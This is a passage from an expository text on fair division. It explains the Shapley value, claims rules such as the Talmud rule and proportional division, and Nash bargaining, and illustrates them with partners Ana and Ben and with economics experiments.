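The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the value i adds by joining them.

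This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the parties to divide everything they earn. Symmetry requires equal payoffs for parties who add the same amount to every group. The dummy player axiom requires that a party who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Additivity requires each party's payoff from two ventures combined to equal the sum of its payoffs from each.

1. A and B can earn 60, and only if both take part. C adds nothing to this, so A and B divide it. Symmetry gives them 30 each.
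2. In the same way, A and C get 30 each from the 60 that they can earn.
3. These two amounts add up to 120, but all three parties together earn only 90. The difference of −30 arises only when all three are present, so symmetry charges each of them 10.
4. A therefore gets 30 + 30 − 10 = 50, and B and C each get 30 − 10 = 20.

We can break up any list of group earnings this way. The Shapley value gives A a larger share because A belongs to two productive pairs, while B and C belong to one each. The rule is still symmetric, because A and B would swap payoffs if they swapped roles. With only two parties, it splits the surplus equally, so Ana gets 60 and Ben gets 40.

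The parties can pay these amounts only if they can transfer money to each other. *Fair Division by Contribution* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when they can't. In its example, a funding agency has $200,000 for five research proposals, each of which can use up to $100,000. Proposals A to E produce 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of social value per thousand dollars. Funding only A and B produces the largest total, 1,310 units, but leaves C with nothing although it is almost as productive as B. Funding all five equally produces 764 units.

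Bei and colleagues use the Shapley value as a target instead. A's target is about 857 units and E's is 40. No division of the budget meets all five targets, so they choose the one that gives everyone the same fraction of their target, 72.2 per cent. A receives $61,900, B $38,900, C $37,800, D $32,500 and E $28,900, and the total value is about 947. A is ten times as productive as E but gets only about twice as much money. With more claimants, the fraction that an agency can guarantee may be much lower, because in the worst case it shrinks with the logarithm of their number.

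The method works only if the agency can measure everyone's results on one scale. It also counts the value a proposal produces as that proposal's payoff, which is reasonable for an agency that cares about research output but less so for two partners who want money to spend on themselves.

### Giving the parties different weights

The Shapley value depends only on what groups can earn. B's data add 60 to A's model, and B's share is the same whether B collected them in a day or a year. *On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) mentions unequal effort as one reason to use weights, along with differences in bargaining ability, patience and the number of people each party represents.

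A weighted Shapley value divides each part of the earnings in proportion to the weights of the parties it depends on. If A has a weight of 2 because building the model took more work, and B and C have a weight of 1 each, A gets 40 of the 60 from each pair. A also bears 15 of the 30 that the parties must give back. This leaves A with 65 and the others with 12.5 each.

But a larger weight can reduce a party's share. Suppose C's data merely duplicate B's, so all three together earn only 60. With equal weights, A gets 40 and B and C get 10 each. The arbitrator then learns that B worked far harder than the others and gives B a weight of 4. B's share falls to 8, while C's rises to 20 and A's falls to 32.

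This happens because of the order in which the parties join. Kalai and Samet show that a weighted Shapley value also averages what each party adds, but parties with larger weights tend to join later. B adds something only by joining after A and before C. The extra weight makes B more likely to join last, when C has already supplied the same data. An arbitrator who wants to reward B's effort should therefore calculate the result before announcing the weight, or compensate B separately for the work.

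Kalai and Samet characterise the weighted values by replacing symmetry with an axiom about partners, a group whose members add nothing unless all are present. The axiom requires that partners receive the same amounts whether they take their shares directly or collect a joint share and bargain over it among themselves. Kalai and Samet stress that their axioms do not imply that any particular weights should be used.

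They also consider a matching axiom for groups in which any one member is as useful as all of them together. With three or more parties, only the equal-weight Shapley value satisfies both axioms along with efficiency, additivity, the dummy player axiom and a requirement that useful parties get something. So symmetry can follow from axioms that don't mention it, and an arbitrator who wants unequal weights has to reject at least one of those axioms.

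### Experiments on earned money

In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) tested whether people follow what he calls the accountability principle when they divide money that others have earned. Under this principle, people's shares should depend only on what they can control. His experiment had 360 participants, most of whom worked in pairs, stuffing letters into envelopes to earn money for a joint account. One person then decided how to divide the money.

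In some sessions everyone earned 50 cents a letter, so earnings differed only because some people finished more letters in five minutes. In the other sessions everyone finished ten letters, but Konow arbitrarily credited one partner with a higher rate, up to 75 cents a letter against the other's 25. Of the people who divided the money but had no stake in it, 87.5 per cent split it exactly equally when only the rates differed. When the number of letters differed, they gave shares close to each person's share of the letters, and 45.8 per cent matched it exactly. That figure rose to 79.2 per cent when Konow removed each partner's individual earnings from the form, so that the people dividing the money could no longer copy them.

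People who divided money between themselves and a partner were less careful. On average they took 64 per cent when their share of the letters was 52 per cent, and 59 per cent when they had done the same work as their partner but been paid at a higher rate. Konow then asked the people paid at the higher rate to divide money between two strangers in the same positions. They gave an average of 56 per cent to the stranger with the higher rate, although they now had nothing to gain. Konow concludes that some of them had persuaded themselves that the arbitrary rate mattered. One explained, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

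Very little can also make people feel that they have earned something. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer reported in 1985 that bargainers took more when they won the stronger position in a game and were told they had earned it than when they got it by a coin toss. Hoffman and other colleagues later saw a similar effect in games where one person decides the whole split. Konow suggests that such contests make self-deception easier. I find this plausible, because winning decided who controlled the money but did nothing to produce it.

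Konow tested one principle, but people may hold different ones. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues estimated how common three principles were among 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student received 300 kroner (about $50 at the time) and chose how much to invest in each of two games with different partners. A random draw determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. In each game, each partner then proposed how to divide the money the two had produced.

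Suppose Ana invests 200 at the high rate and produces 800, while Ben invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. A strict egalitarian would give them 500 each. A libertarian in the tradition of the philosopher Robert Nozick would let each keep what they produced. A liberal egalitarian, who holds people responsible only for their choices, would divide the money in proportion to the investments, giving Ana 667 and Ben 333.

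Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent were liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent were libertarians. These shares are statistical estimates because most students offered less than any of the three ideals required, and the standard errors are 7 to 9 percentage points. The average offer was 27 per cent, and 31 per cent of offers were zero.

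This study is weaker evidence about effort than it first appears. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all their money, nearly always 200 in one game and 100 in the other. So a student who had "contributed more" than a partner in one game had usually put the smaller amount into the other game. Some students may have preferred an equal split because they noticed this. Those students might still reward a partner who had worked three times as long.

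More recent studies suggest that the mix of ideals varies between groups. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) reports that MBA students at an Ivy League university chose more unequal earnings than the average American does. They were highly sensitive to merit but less likely to hold strictly meritocratic views. In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) combined games with large surveys in the United States and five European countries, and again found egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats. An arbitrator therefore can't assume that both parties will accept a division by contribution just because she considers it fair.

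### Experiments on joint production

In the experiments by Konow and by Cappelen and colleagues, each person produced a separate amount and the experimenters pooled the two, so nobody's work made anyone else's more valuable. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked impartial people to divide earnings that depended on who worked together. In one case, three musicians can earn $900 as a trio. As duos, musicians 1 and 2 can earn $800, 1 and 3 can earn $600, and 2 and 3 can earn $400. None can perform alone.

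The Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200. On average, people chose a mixture of these values and an equal split. In the main experiment, where the recipients earned their contributions by answering quiz questions, the Shapley values had a weight of about 37 per cent. The weight was about one and a half times as large in the version with musicians, so the musicians would get roughly $355, $300 and $245. People also tended to give something to recipients who added nothing to any group, which violates the dummy player axiom.

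The results hardly changed when de Clippel and Rozen assigned the contributions at random instead of using a quiz. This seems to conflict with Konow's finding that people ignore arbitrary differences. But the people dividing the money never saw how well anyone had done on the quiz, so they may have attributed the contributions to luck in both versions. Or they may have wanted to reward a useful partner regardless of why that partner was useful.

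People may also judge contributions by whichever number is easiest to understand. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) describes two online experiments, with 75 and 74 participants after exclusions, in which people divided gold that three friends had earned in a video game. In every scenario of the first experiment, at least 25 of the 75 participants divided the gold equally. Those who didn't gave far more weight to what the players could earn alone than the Shapley value does.

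In one case from the second experiment, Alice and Bob could each earn 10 alone and Charlie could earn nothing. Alice and Charlie could earn 40 together, Alice and Bob 30, Bob and Charlie 10, and all three 60. The Shapley values are 30 for Alice and 15 each for Bob and Charlie, because Charlie's value to Alice makes up for his earning nothing alone. Yet most of the unequal divisions in cases like this favoured both Alice and Bob over Charlie. An arbitrator who proposes the Shapley value here should have the table of joining orders ready, because Bob is likely to complain.

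### Does the larger contributor deserve more?

One of the two arguments for rewarding larger contributions is about incentives. Suppose an extra hour of Ana's time would add 10 to the venture but require effort that she counts as a loss of 6. If she expects half of everything, she gets only 5 for the hour and won't work it, although a different split of the 10 would leave both partners better off. This is a good reason to agree *in advance* that hours will count. It is a much weaker reason to reward hours after the work is finished, except as a signal to future partners.

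The other argument is that Ana deserves more because she did more. This can apply after the fact, but it depends on why she could do more. In Konow's experiment, people with no stake mostly ignored a higher rate per letter when it came from a random draw. A libertarian would object that Ana still produced the extra money and nobody else has a better claim to it. That objection has some force if her product is separate from Ben's, but much less if she couldn't have produced anything without him.

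Effort can also depend on opportunities. When Ana worked 60 hours and Ben 20, dividing in proportion to hours gave them 75 and 25. But suppose Ben was caring for a sick parent and had only 30 hours free, while Ana had 90. Each gave the venture two thirds of their free time, so dividing in proportion to that fraction gives them 50 each. Someone who wants to reward only what people control has a strong reason to prefer the equal division. Dividing by share of free time is difficult in practice, though, because Ben would have to reveal private facts that Ana could not easily check.

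The Shapley value is also sensitive to luck. If only A and B exist, they can earn 60 and B gets 30. If C appears with different data, B's payoff falls to 20, and if C's data are an exact copy of B's, it falls to 10, though B did the same work in all three cases. Like a market price, the payoff reflects how scarce B's contribution is as well as how useful it is. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what A should pay for data, but a poor measure of what B deserves for collecting them.

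Some contributions can't be separated. If Ana writes the music for a song and Ben writes the words, the song earns 100, and neither part is worth anything alone, then each of them adds 100 to what the other could earn. Their contributions add up to 200, but there is only 100 to divide. The Shapley value gives them 50 each by symmetry, because nothing in the earnings favours either of them. Ana can argue that the music took longer to write, but she can't show that it produced more of the money.

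In many teams, only the members know who did what. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) argues that sharing schemes based on marginal contributions are unsuitable there because individual contributions are subjective information. The arbitrator must rely on the partners' accounts, and their memories tend to favour themselves. Konow describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which people negotiated a legal case as plaintiff or defendant. Those who learned their role only after reading the case and estimating a fair settlement were more likely to settle, and settled faster. Ana and Ben would likewise find it easier to agree on what counts as a contribution before they start work, when neither knows who will end up doing more.

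## How should unequal claims be met?

Suppose Ana and Ben do settle this before they start. They expect their venture to earn 150 and sign a contract that promises Ana 90 and Ben 60. The venture earns only 100, and the contract doesn't cover a shortfall.

They now face a claims problem, in which the parties' claims add up to more than there is to divide. A claim is an amount that someone has a recognised ground to demand, such as a contract, a loan or a will. The arbitrator no longer has to work out what each partner's effort was worth, because the contract already settles that. She only has to decide who bears the shortfall of 50.

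Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal study of these problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. Some of the rules are much older. Thomson attributes one to Aristotle and two to the twelfth-century scholar Maimonides.

Let E be the amount available and cᵢ the claim of party i. A claims rule divides E among the parties, giving each at least zero and no more than their claim.

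### Four ways to divide 100

The *proportional rule* pays everyone the same fraction of their claim:

E/(c₁ + … + cₙ)

Here the fraction is 100/150, or two thirds, so Ana gets 60 and Ben gets 40.

The *constrained equal awards rule* gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claim. Party i gets the smaller of cᵢ and λ, where λ is the number that makes the awards add up to E. Ana and Ben get 50 each. If Ben had claimed only 40, he would get 40 and Ana would get the other 60.

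The *constrained equal losses rule* subtracts the same amount λ from each claim, but never takes an award below zero. Party i gets cᵢ − λ, or nothing if that is negative. The partners' claims exceed the amount available by 50, so each loses 25. Ana gets 65 and Ben gets 35.

The *Talmud rule* combines the last two rules and switches between them when everyone has half of their claim.

1. If E is no more than half of the total claims, halve every claim and apply constrained equal awards.
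2. If E is larger, pay everyone half of their claim. Then divide the rest by constrained equal losses, using the unpaid halves as the claims.

Half of Ana's claim is 45 and half of Ben's is 30, so paying both halves uses 75. The unpaid halves also total 75, but only 25 remains. The partners split the shortfall of 50 equally, losing 25 each. Ana therefore gets another 20 and Ben another 5, for totals of 65 and 35.

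With two claimants, an easier method called concede-and-divide gives the same result. Ben claims 60 of the 100, so he concedes 40 to Ana. Ana claims 90, so she concedes 10 to Ben. They both claim the other 50 and split it equally, so Ana gets 65 and Ben gets 35.

The Talmud and equal losses rules agree here because the amount available, 100, is more than the larger claim, 90. When there is less than 90 to divide, the two rules give different awards, as the first two rows of the table show. Each cell gives Ana's award and then Ben's, for the same claims of 90 and 60.

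| Available | Proportional | Constrained equal awards | Constrained equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 / 12 | 15 / 15 | 30 / 0 | 15 / 15 |
| 60 | 36 / 24 | 30 / 30 | 45 / 15 | 30 / 30 |
| 100 | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 |
| 140 | 84 / 56 | 80 / 60 | 85 / 55 | 85 / 55 |

### The Talmud's three creditors

*Game Theory in the Talmud* (Aumann, 2002) describes the ancient puzzle that gives the Talmud rule its name. A man dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300, and his estate is too small to pay them all in full. The Talmud gives a division for each of three possible estate sizes.

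| Estate | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The top row looks like equal division and the bottom row looks proportional. The middle row matches neither, since equal division of 200 would give each creditor 66⅔, and proportional division would give them 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. Scholars have written about this for some 1,500 years, according to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*.

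Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, two game theorists in Jerusalem, published the solution in 1985 in *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*. As they recount there, they first turned the three cases into games and tried known solutions. One of them, the nucleolus, which makes the worst-off groups as well off as possible, matched every number. But David Schmeidler invented the nucleolus only in 1969, so Rabbi Nathan, who made the ruling, can't have used it, and there had to be another explanation.

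It turned out to be concede-and-divide, applied to every *pair* of creditors. In the middle row, the creditors with claims of 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100 of this, so he concedes 25. They split the other 100 equally and end up with 50 and 75. The creditors with claims of 200 and 300 receive 150 between them, which each claims in full, so they get 75 each. The remaining pair works like the first. In each row, only the division in the text passes this test for all three pairs. The political scientist Marek Kaminski later showed how to build glassware that divides a liquid, representing the estate, in the same way.

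This explains the numbers but doesn't show that they are fair. The case for the rule is that it protects the smaller creditors from getting nothing when there is little to share, and spreads the loss evenly when most of the debt can be paid. But an arbitrator who doesn't think one half is a special point has little reason to switch methods when the estate covers half the debt.

### Equal claims and unequal ones

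If Ana and Ben had both claimed 90, all four rules would give them 50 each. This property is called equal treatment of equals, and *Historical claims problems* (2025) describes it as the basic impartiality requirement for a claims rule. Under all four rules, whoever claims more receives at least as much as the other person and bears at least as large a loss.

A symmetric bargaining solution would give the partners 50 each regardless of what the contract promised them or how many hours they had worked. If the arbitrator adds their contractual claims to the description of the problem, as she could add their hours, she can award 60 and 40 and still treat the partners alike.

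Impartiality therefore doesn't determine which rule to use. Ana's claim exceeds Ben's by 30, and the rules differ in how much of that gap they keep in the awards. Constrained equal awards gives each of them 50, the proportional rule gives Ana 20 more than Ben, and constrained equal losses gives her the full 30 more.

How much of Ana's extra 30 to honour depends on why she claims it. Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, suggests compensating people for differences they aren't responsible for, and rewarding or penalising them for those they are. Suppose Ana and Ben are farmers dividing 100 units of water. If Ana claims more because she chose to plant a thirsty crop, equal awards would give her no extra water, so she would bear the result of her choice. If she claims more because her soil drains faster, equal losses would give her the full 30 extra.

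For loans, the proportional rule has a more practical advantage. Creditors can sell debts or divide them, and it would be odd if that changed what they recovered. Suppose Ben splits his claim of 60 into two claims of 30 and gives one to his cousin. Under constrained equal awards, Ben and his cousin get 30 each, so the same debt brings in 60 instead of 50. Under constrained equal losses, the two claims bring in 26.7 instead of 35, so small creditors have a reason to merge under that rule. Under the proportional rule, they bring in 40 either way. This rule is also the most commonly used, according to *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023).

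Giménez-Gómez, Osório and Peris (2015), in *From Bargaining Solutions to Claims Rules*, quote another defence of proportionality, by Joseph Malkevitch. Instead of dividing the 100 now, the arbitrator could invest it until it grew to 150 and then pay both claims in full. The present value of those payments is 60 for Ana and 40 for Ben. This argument assumes that the claims don't earn interest while the partners wait. If they earned interest at the same rate as the investment, there would never be enough money to pay them in full.

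The proportional rule is harder to defend when one claim is very large. Suppose the contract had promised Ana 1,000, with Ben's claim still 60. The proportional rule would then give her 94.3 of the 100, and constrained equal losses would give her everything. The Talmud rule would give her 70, the same as if she had claimed 100, because it ignores any part of a claim above E. Someone who thinks that nobody can have a claim to money that isn't there will prefer the Talmud rule, which also limits what a party can gain by exaggerating.

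An arbitrator who can't choose between two rules can sometimes combine them. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that first pays everyone a fixed baseline, or their whole claim if that is smaller, and then divides the rest in proportion to the unpaid claims. With a baseline of 20, Ana and Ben have unpaid claims of 70 and 40 and divide the remaining 60, so they end up with 58.2 and 41.8. A baseline of zero gives the proportional rule, and a baseline of 50 gives equal awards. The combined rule suits an arbitrator who wants to guarantee everyone something to live on and otherwise treat the claims as debts, but she still has to justify the size of the baseline.

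### When may one claimant go first?

Instead of sharing the shortfall, the arbitrator could use the sequential priority rule, which ranks the claimants and pays them in order until the money runs out. If Ana ranks first, she gets 90 and Ben gets 10. If Ben ranks first, he gets 60 and Ana gets 40. The rule doesn't treat equal claims equally. If Ana and Ben each claimed 90, whoever ranked first would get 90 and the other would get 10.

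Priority can look like an arbitrary exception, but it follows naturally from some reasonable axioms. Moulin (2000), in *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods*, imposes these four:

- *Consistency*: if some claimants take their awards and leave, applying the rule to the others and the remaining money doesn't change their awards.
- *Upper composition*: the awards are the same whether the money arrives all at once or in instalments, with each instalment divided according to the claims still unpaid.
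- *Lower composition*: if there turns out to be less money than expected, the arbitrator can start from the original claims or treat the awards already announced as the claims, and get the same result.
- *Scale invariance*: the unit of measurement makes no difference.

Only the proportional, constrained equal awards and constrained equal losses rules satisfy these axioms and also treat equal claims equally. The Talmud rule does not qualify because its result depends on the schedule of payments. Suppose 60 arrives first and 40 later. The Talmud rule divides the 60 into 30 and 30, which leaves unpaid claims of 60 and 30. It then divides the 40 into 25 and 15. Ana ends up with 55 and Ben with 45, compared with 65 and 35 if all the money had come at once, so Ben would prefer instalments.

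When Moulin drops equal treatment and keeps the four axioms, the remaining rules sort claimants into priority classes. Everyone in a higher class is paid in full before anyone in a lower class gets anything. Within a class, the arbitrator can use the proportional rule or a weighted version of equal awards or equal losses. Dropping symmetry from Nash's axioms left only weighted versions of his solution, provided that both parties had to gain something. Moulin has no such condition to protect the lower classes, so one claimant can take everything.

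A ranking is easiest to defend when the parties agreed to it and it affected the terms. Suppose Ana and Ben are lenders instead of partners. Ana accepted a low interest rate in return for being first in line, and Ben charged a higher rate because he would be second. Splitting the loss equally would take away the protection Ana gave up interest to get, while letting Ben keep his extra interest. Here the rank is part of the claim, and any other lender who signed Ana's contract would have the same rank. So the arbitrator still treats equals equally if she includes ranks in the description.

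Ranking is also hard to avoid when a partial award is useless, as with a ventilator. When goods come in whole units, Moulin's first three axioms allow only priority rules. Delacretaz gives the examples of medical guidelines, which rank patients partly by how much they are likely to benefit, and of New York and Boston, which use priorities to allocate public school seats. These rankings use facts about the claimants that officials can state and apply to everyone. If two patients have the same rank, a lottery at least gives them equal chances.

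When the parties are dividing money, the arbitrator can replace the lottery by paying each party the average of what they would get under the possible orders. Ana would get 90 if she went first and 40 if she went second, so she gets 65, and Ben gets 35. Thomson calls this the random arrival rule. Like the Shapley value, it averages over orders of arrival, and with two claimants it always gives the same result as concede-and-divide.

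Paying whoever asks first is a much worse idea. It is at least a stated rule that applies to everyone, but it rewards creditors for rushing to court at the first sign of trouble, which could ruin a business that would otherwise have recovered. Even a good reason for favouring Ana may not justify giving her full priority. If the venture had earned 90, full priority would have given her all of it and Ben nothing. An arbitrator who thinks Ana's claim is only somewhat stronger should use weights instead, or pay a larger fraction of her claim than of Ben's.

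### Claims in a bargaining problem

Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, turned claims problems into bargaining problems and recovered old claims rules by applying well-known bargaining solutions. To do the same for Ana and Ben, let x₁ and x₂ be their awards, each capped at the person's claim. The feasible set contains all non-negative awards with x₁ ≤ 90, x₂ ≤ 60 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

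The Nash solution then gives the same result as constrained equal awards. The product x₁x₂ is largest at 50 each, which is below both caps, so the caps make no difference, as with the earlier cap on Ben's pay. An arbitrator who uses the symmetric Nash solution therefore ignores Ana's larger claim.

Giménez-Gómez and colleagues credit Dagan and Volij with this result. They prove it again by describing each outcome in terms of the fraction of each person's claim that is met, and they show that several other solutions also match claims rules. The table gives their results in money rather than fractions. In the last two rows, the partners divide the full 100.

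| What the arbitrator does | Matching claims rule | Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises x₁x₂ (Nash) | Constrained equal awards | 50 / 50 |
| Maximises x₁^90 × x₂^60 (Nash, weighted by claims) | Proportional | 60 / 40 |
| Gives equal fractions of the largest possible gains (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | Proportional, after cutting any claim above E down to E | 60 / 40 |
| Maximises (x₁ − 40)(x₂ − 10) (Nash, starting from what each concedes) | Concede-and-divide | 65 / 35 |
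| Maximises (90 − x₁)(60 − x₂), the product of the losses | Constrained equal losses | 65 / 35 |

Nash's axioms don't specify where the weights should come from. In the second row, they come from the claims, so the arbitrator has a number that both partners can check, and the weights change when the claims do. The third row gives the same award without weights.

Weighting by claims works this well only when utility is proportional to money. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben divide one unit of a good, Ana is averse to risk, and the frontier is u₂ = 2(1 − u₁²). If a contract promised Ana three quarters of the good and Ben half, their claims would again be in the ratio 3:2, so Ana's weight would be 0.6. The weighted Nash solution would give her only 43 per cent of the good, less than Ben, although her claim is larger. The weight raises her share from 33 per cent, but her aversion to risk lowers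 it by more.

A more direct approach is to put the claims into the problem. *Bargaining problems with claims* (Chun and Thomson, 1992) adds a claims point c to Nash's feasible set S and disagreement point d. The claims point lies outside S because the parties can't all have what they claim. The paper's example, quoted in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003), is a firm that made commitments to its workers and managers before its industry declined. Karos warns against confusing claims with disagreement points. Ben can have a claim to 60 and still accept 40, because he would get nothing without an agreement.

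Chun and Thomson's proportional solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from d to c. When the partners divide 100 in money, this gives 60 and 40. If Ana could earn 20 without an agreement, the line would start at (20, 0), and she would get 63.1.

Walter Bossert's alternative, published in 1993, starts at the claims point and subtracts the same amount of utility from everyone until the outcome is feasible, without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. With money, this gives 65 and 35, the same split as constrained equal losses.

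When the partners divide the good, Ana's promised three quarters would give her a utility of 0.866, and Ben's promised half would give him a utility of 1. Chun and Thomson's solution gives Ana 57 per cent, and Bossert's gives her 56 per cent. If we record Ben's utility in units twice as large, Chun and Thomson's division doesn't change, but Bossert's solution gives Ana 59 per cent. Bossert's solution, like the egalitarian one, therefore makes sense only if we can compare the partners' utilities.

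Both solutions can waste money, as *Efficient solutions for bargaining problems with claims* (1994) points out. Suppose a regulation caps Ana's pay at 50 but her claim is still 90. The line from (0, 0) to (90, 60) leaves the feasible set at (50, 33.3), so 16.7 goes to nobody. Bossert's solution stops at (50, 20) and wastes 30. The paper extends both solutions so that anyone who can still gain keeps gaining. Ben would then get 50, still less than his claim of 60.

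### An experiment with claims that cannot all be met

Gächter and Riedl tested whether such claims affect what people agree to when they are free to ignore the claims. They paired 90 first-year students in Vienna and asked each pair to imagine heading two departments in the same firm. Each student answered 16 general-knowledge questions. Under the firm's pay policy, whoever in the pair did better earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830.

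Each pair then rolled two dice, which gave them a 1/12 chance of receiving these amounts. Otherwise the firm's salary budget fell from 2,490 points to 2,050, and they had 15 minutes to exchange offers and messages over a computer network and agree on how to divide it. If they failed, each got only a fee for showing up. The quiz winner had no special power at this stage, so the bargaining problem was symmetric apart from the claims. In earlier experiments without claims, almost everyone in this position split the money equally.

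Here only 11 per cent of agreements were equal splits. The winner got 60.5 per cent on average, and the most common agreement was the proportional split, which gives the winner two thirds. Before bargaining, each student said privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, winners answered 64.0 per cent for the winner, and losers answered 61.6 per cent. So the losers mostly accepted that they should get less, even though this cost them money. Of the 28 messages in which losers argued about fairness, 13 supported a larger share for the winner.

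Gächter and Riedl conclude that the claims gave the students a "moral property right", separate from any legal right. They compare the results with two benchmarks, the equal split and the proportional split, but other claims rules predict different divisions. Constrained equal awards would give the loser his full claim of 830 points and the winner the remaining 1,220, or 59.5 per cent, which is very close to the average agreement. Constrained equal losses and the Talmud rule would both give the winner 70.2 per cent. The cluster at two thirds suggests that many pairs thought in proportions, but the average alone is also consistent with constrained equal awards. An equal split breaks every claims rule, because it gives the loser 1,025 points, 195 more than he claimed.

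The results also don't show that people set rewards in proportion to performance. The winners answered only 2.7 more questions correctly on average, and the students learned who had won but not by how much. The 2:1 ratio came from the firm's policy. The students respected a rule they had known about before the quiz, which is closer to honouring a contract than to measuring a contribution.

Respect for claims didn't prevent conflict. Of the 44 pairs who bargained for real money, seven failed to agree. In about half of the pairs, the winner's view of a fair share for the winner was larger than the loser's. When these pairs agreed, they took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for the others. A mediator who privately asks each side what a neutral person would award could therefore learn early which negotiations will be difficult.

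Asking the question sooner didn't help. In a second experiment, 22 pairs of students gave their opinion of a fair division before taking the quiz, when nobody knew who would win. The future winners and losers gave almost the same answers, 61.8 and 62.3 per cent. Yet they didn't settle faster, five of the 22 pairs failed to agree, and their answers no longer predicted how they bargained. In Babcock's legal case, by contrast, people who judged fairness before learning their role settled more often. Gächter and Riedl suggest that the students reconsidered what was fair once they knew their claims. An opinion given in advance doesn't bind anyone, so Ana and Ben would have been better off writing a rule for shortfalls into their contract.

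## Should higher stakes or greater need change the split?

A contract can settle what Ana and Ben owe each other, but it doesn't record how much the money matters to each of them. Ana may need her share for rent, while Ben would save his. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions ignore this difference in stakes, but symmetry isn't the axiom that makes them do so. An arbitrator who feels that the difference should change the split may wrongly blame symmetry because it treats the partners alike. A solution that does count stakes may also give Ana less.

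### Why stakes drop out

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 60 poker chips, which either of them can cash in for one cent each. If they disagree, they get nothing. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give them 30 chips each. If the cashier instead pays Ben two cents a chip, he has twice as much to gain, but both solutions still give them 30 chips each, so he gets 60 cents and Ana gets 30.

The cause is scale invariance, which theorists defend on the grounds that utility has no natural unit. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, use a similar example with chips to show that the axiom goes further than this argument justifies. We measured Ben's utility the same way throughout, but the value of his chips changed. Under the axiom, that real change counts as a change of units.

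Dropping symmetry does not make the Nash split depend on the stakes. With weights of 2:1 in Ana's favour, the weighted Nash solution gives her 40 chips whether Ben's are worth one cent or two. The egalitarian solution, which keeps symmetry but drops scale invariance, gives them 30 chips each when Ben's are worth one cent, but 40 to Ana and 20 to Ben when his are worth two, so that each gains 40 cents.

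The egalitarian solution takes chips away from the person whose stakes went up. The proportional solutions do the same from a different starting point. With weights of 2:1, Ana goes from 40 chips to 48. A rule that maximises the sum of utilities does the opposite and gives Ben all 60. An arbitrator who wants stakes to count must therefore decide whether Ben should get more chips because each one is worth more to him, or fewer because he needs fewer to do as well as Ana.

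A scale-invariant solution can still respond to what people want. If there were also some tokens that only Ana could cash in, the Nash solution would give them all to her. The axiom only rules out counting how much the whole deal matters to one person compared with the other.

### Risk aversion and the poor bargainer

Although the units of utility don't affect the split, the shape of a person's utility function does. That is why a risk-averse Ana, whose utility was the square root of her share, got only a third of the good in the earlier example. If she and Ben divide 100 in money instead and start with 50 each, one more unit would raise Ana's utility by about 1 per cent and Ben's by 2 per cent, so moving money from Ana to Ben increases the product of their gains. The product keeps rising until Ana has 33.3 and Ben has 66.7, where one more unit would raise either person's utility by 1.5 per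 cent.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general result of this kind in 1981. Kıbrıs explains that your payoff rises under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions when your opponent becomes more risk-averse.

A common objection to using the Nash solution as a standard of fairness is that it can give a poor person less the poorer she is when she bargains with someone rich. Suppose Ben is so rich that every unit of the 100 matters equally to him. Ana's utility is the logarithm of all the money she has, so doubling her money always adds the same amount of utility. The Nash solution gives her 45 if she starts with savings of 100, 34 if she starts with 10, and 23 if she starts with 1.

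As with patience, this may be a good prediction, but it is a bad reason for an award. Volij and Winter point out that the Nash solution divides the money with certainty here, so the agreement itself involves no risk. In Roth's interpretation, Ana's attitude to risk matters because each side is unsure what the other will do and the talks might break down. But Nash's model includes no probability of breakdown, and an arbitrator's award would remove that danger anyway.

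Volij and Winter also repeat the analysis with a different theory of choice, which separates a person's attitude to risk from how much an extra unit of money is worth to them. Under that theory, if both parties dislike risk, making one of them more risk-averse doesn't change the Nash division. So Ana's small share depends on a measure of utility that doesn't distinguish her dislike of risk from her need for the first few units of money.

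The 1981 result also has exceptions. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) finds that when the agreement is itself a gamble that could leave a party worse off than no deal, a more risk-averse party must get better terms to compensate for the risk. In laboratory experiments in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, people who took whatever was left after the other side's fixed payment could likewise benefit from bearing that risk.

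The result also holds only if one bargainer is more averse than the other to *every* risk. Rausser and Simon (2016) prove in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* that someone can be more averse to every risk except those involving a breakdown or a similarly bad outcome, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. An arbitrator who learns only that Ana is generally cautious therefore can't tell whether the Nash solution would raise or lower her share.

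### Comparing one person's utility with another's

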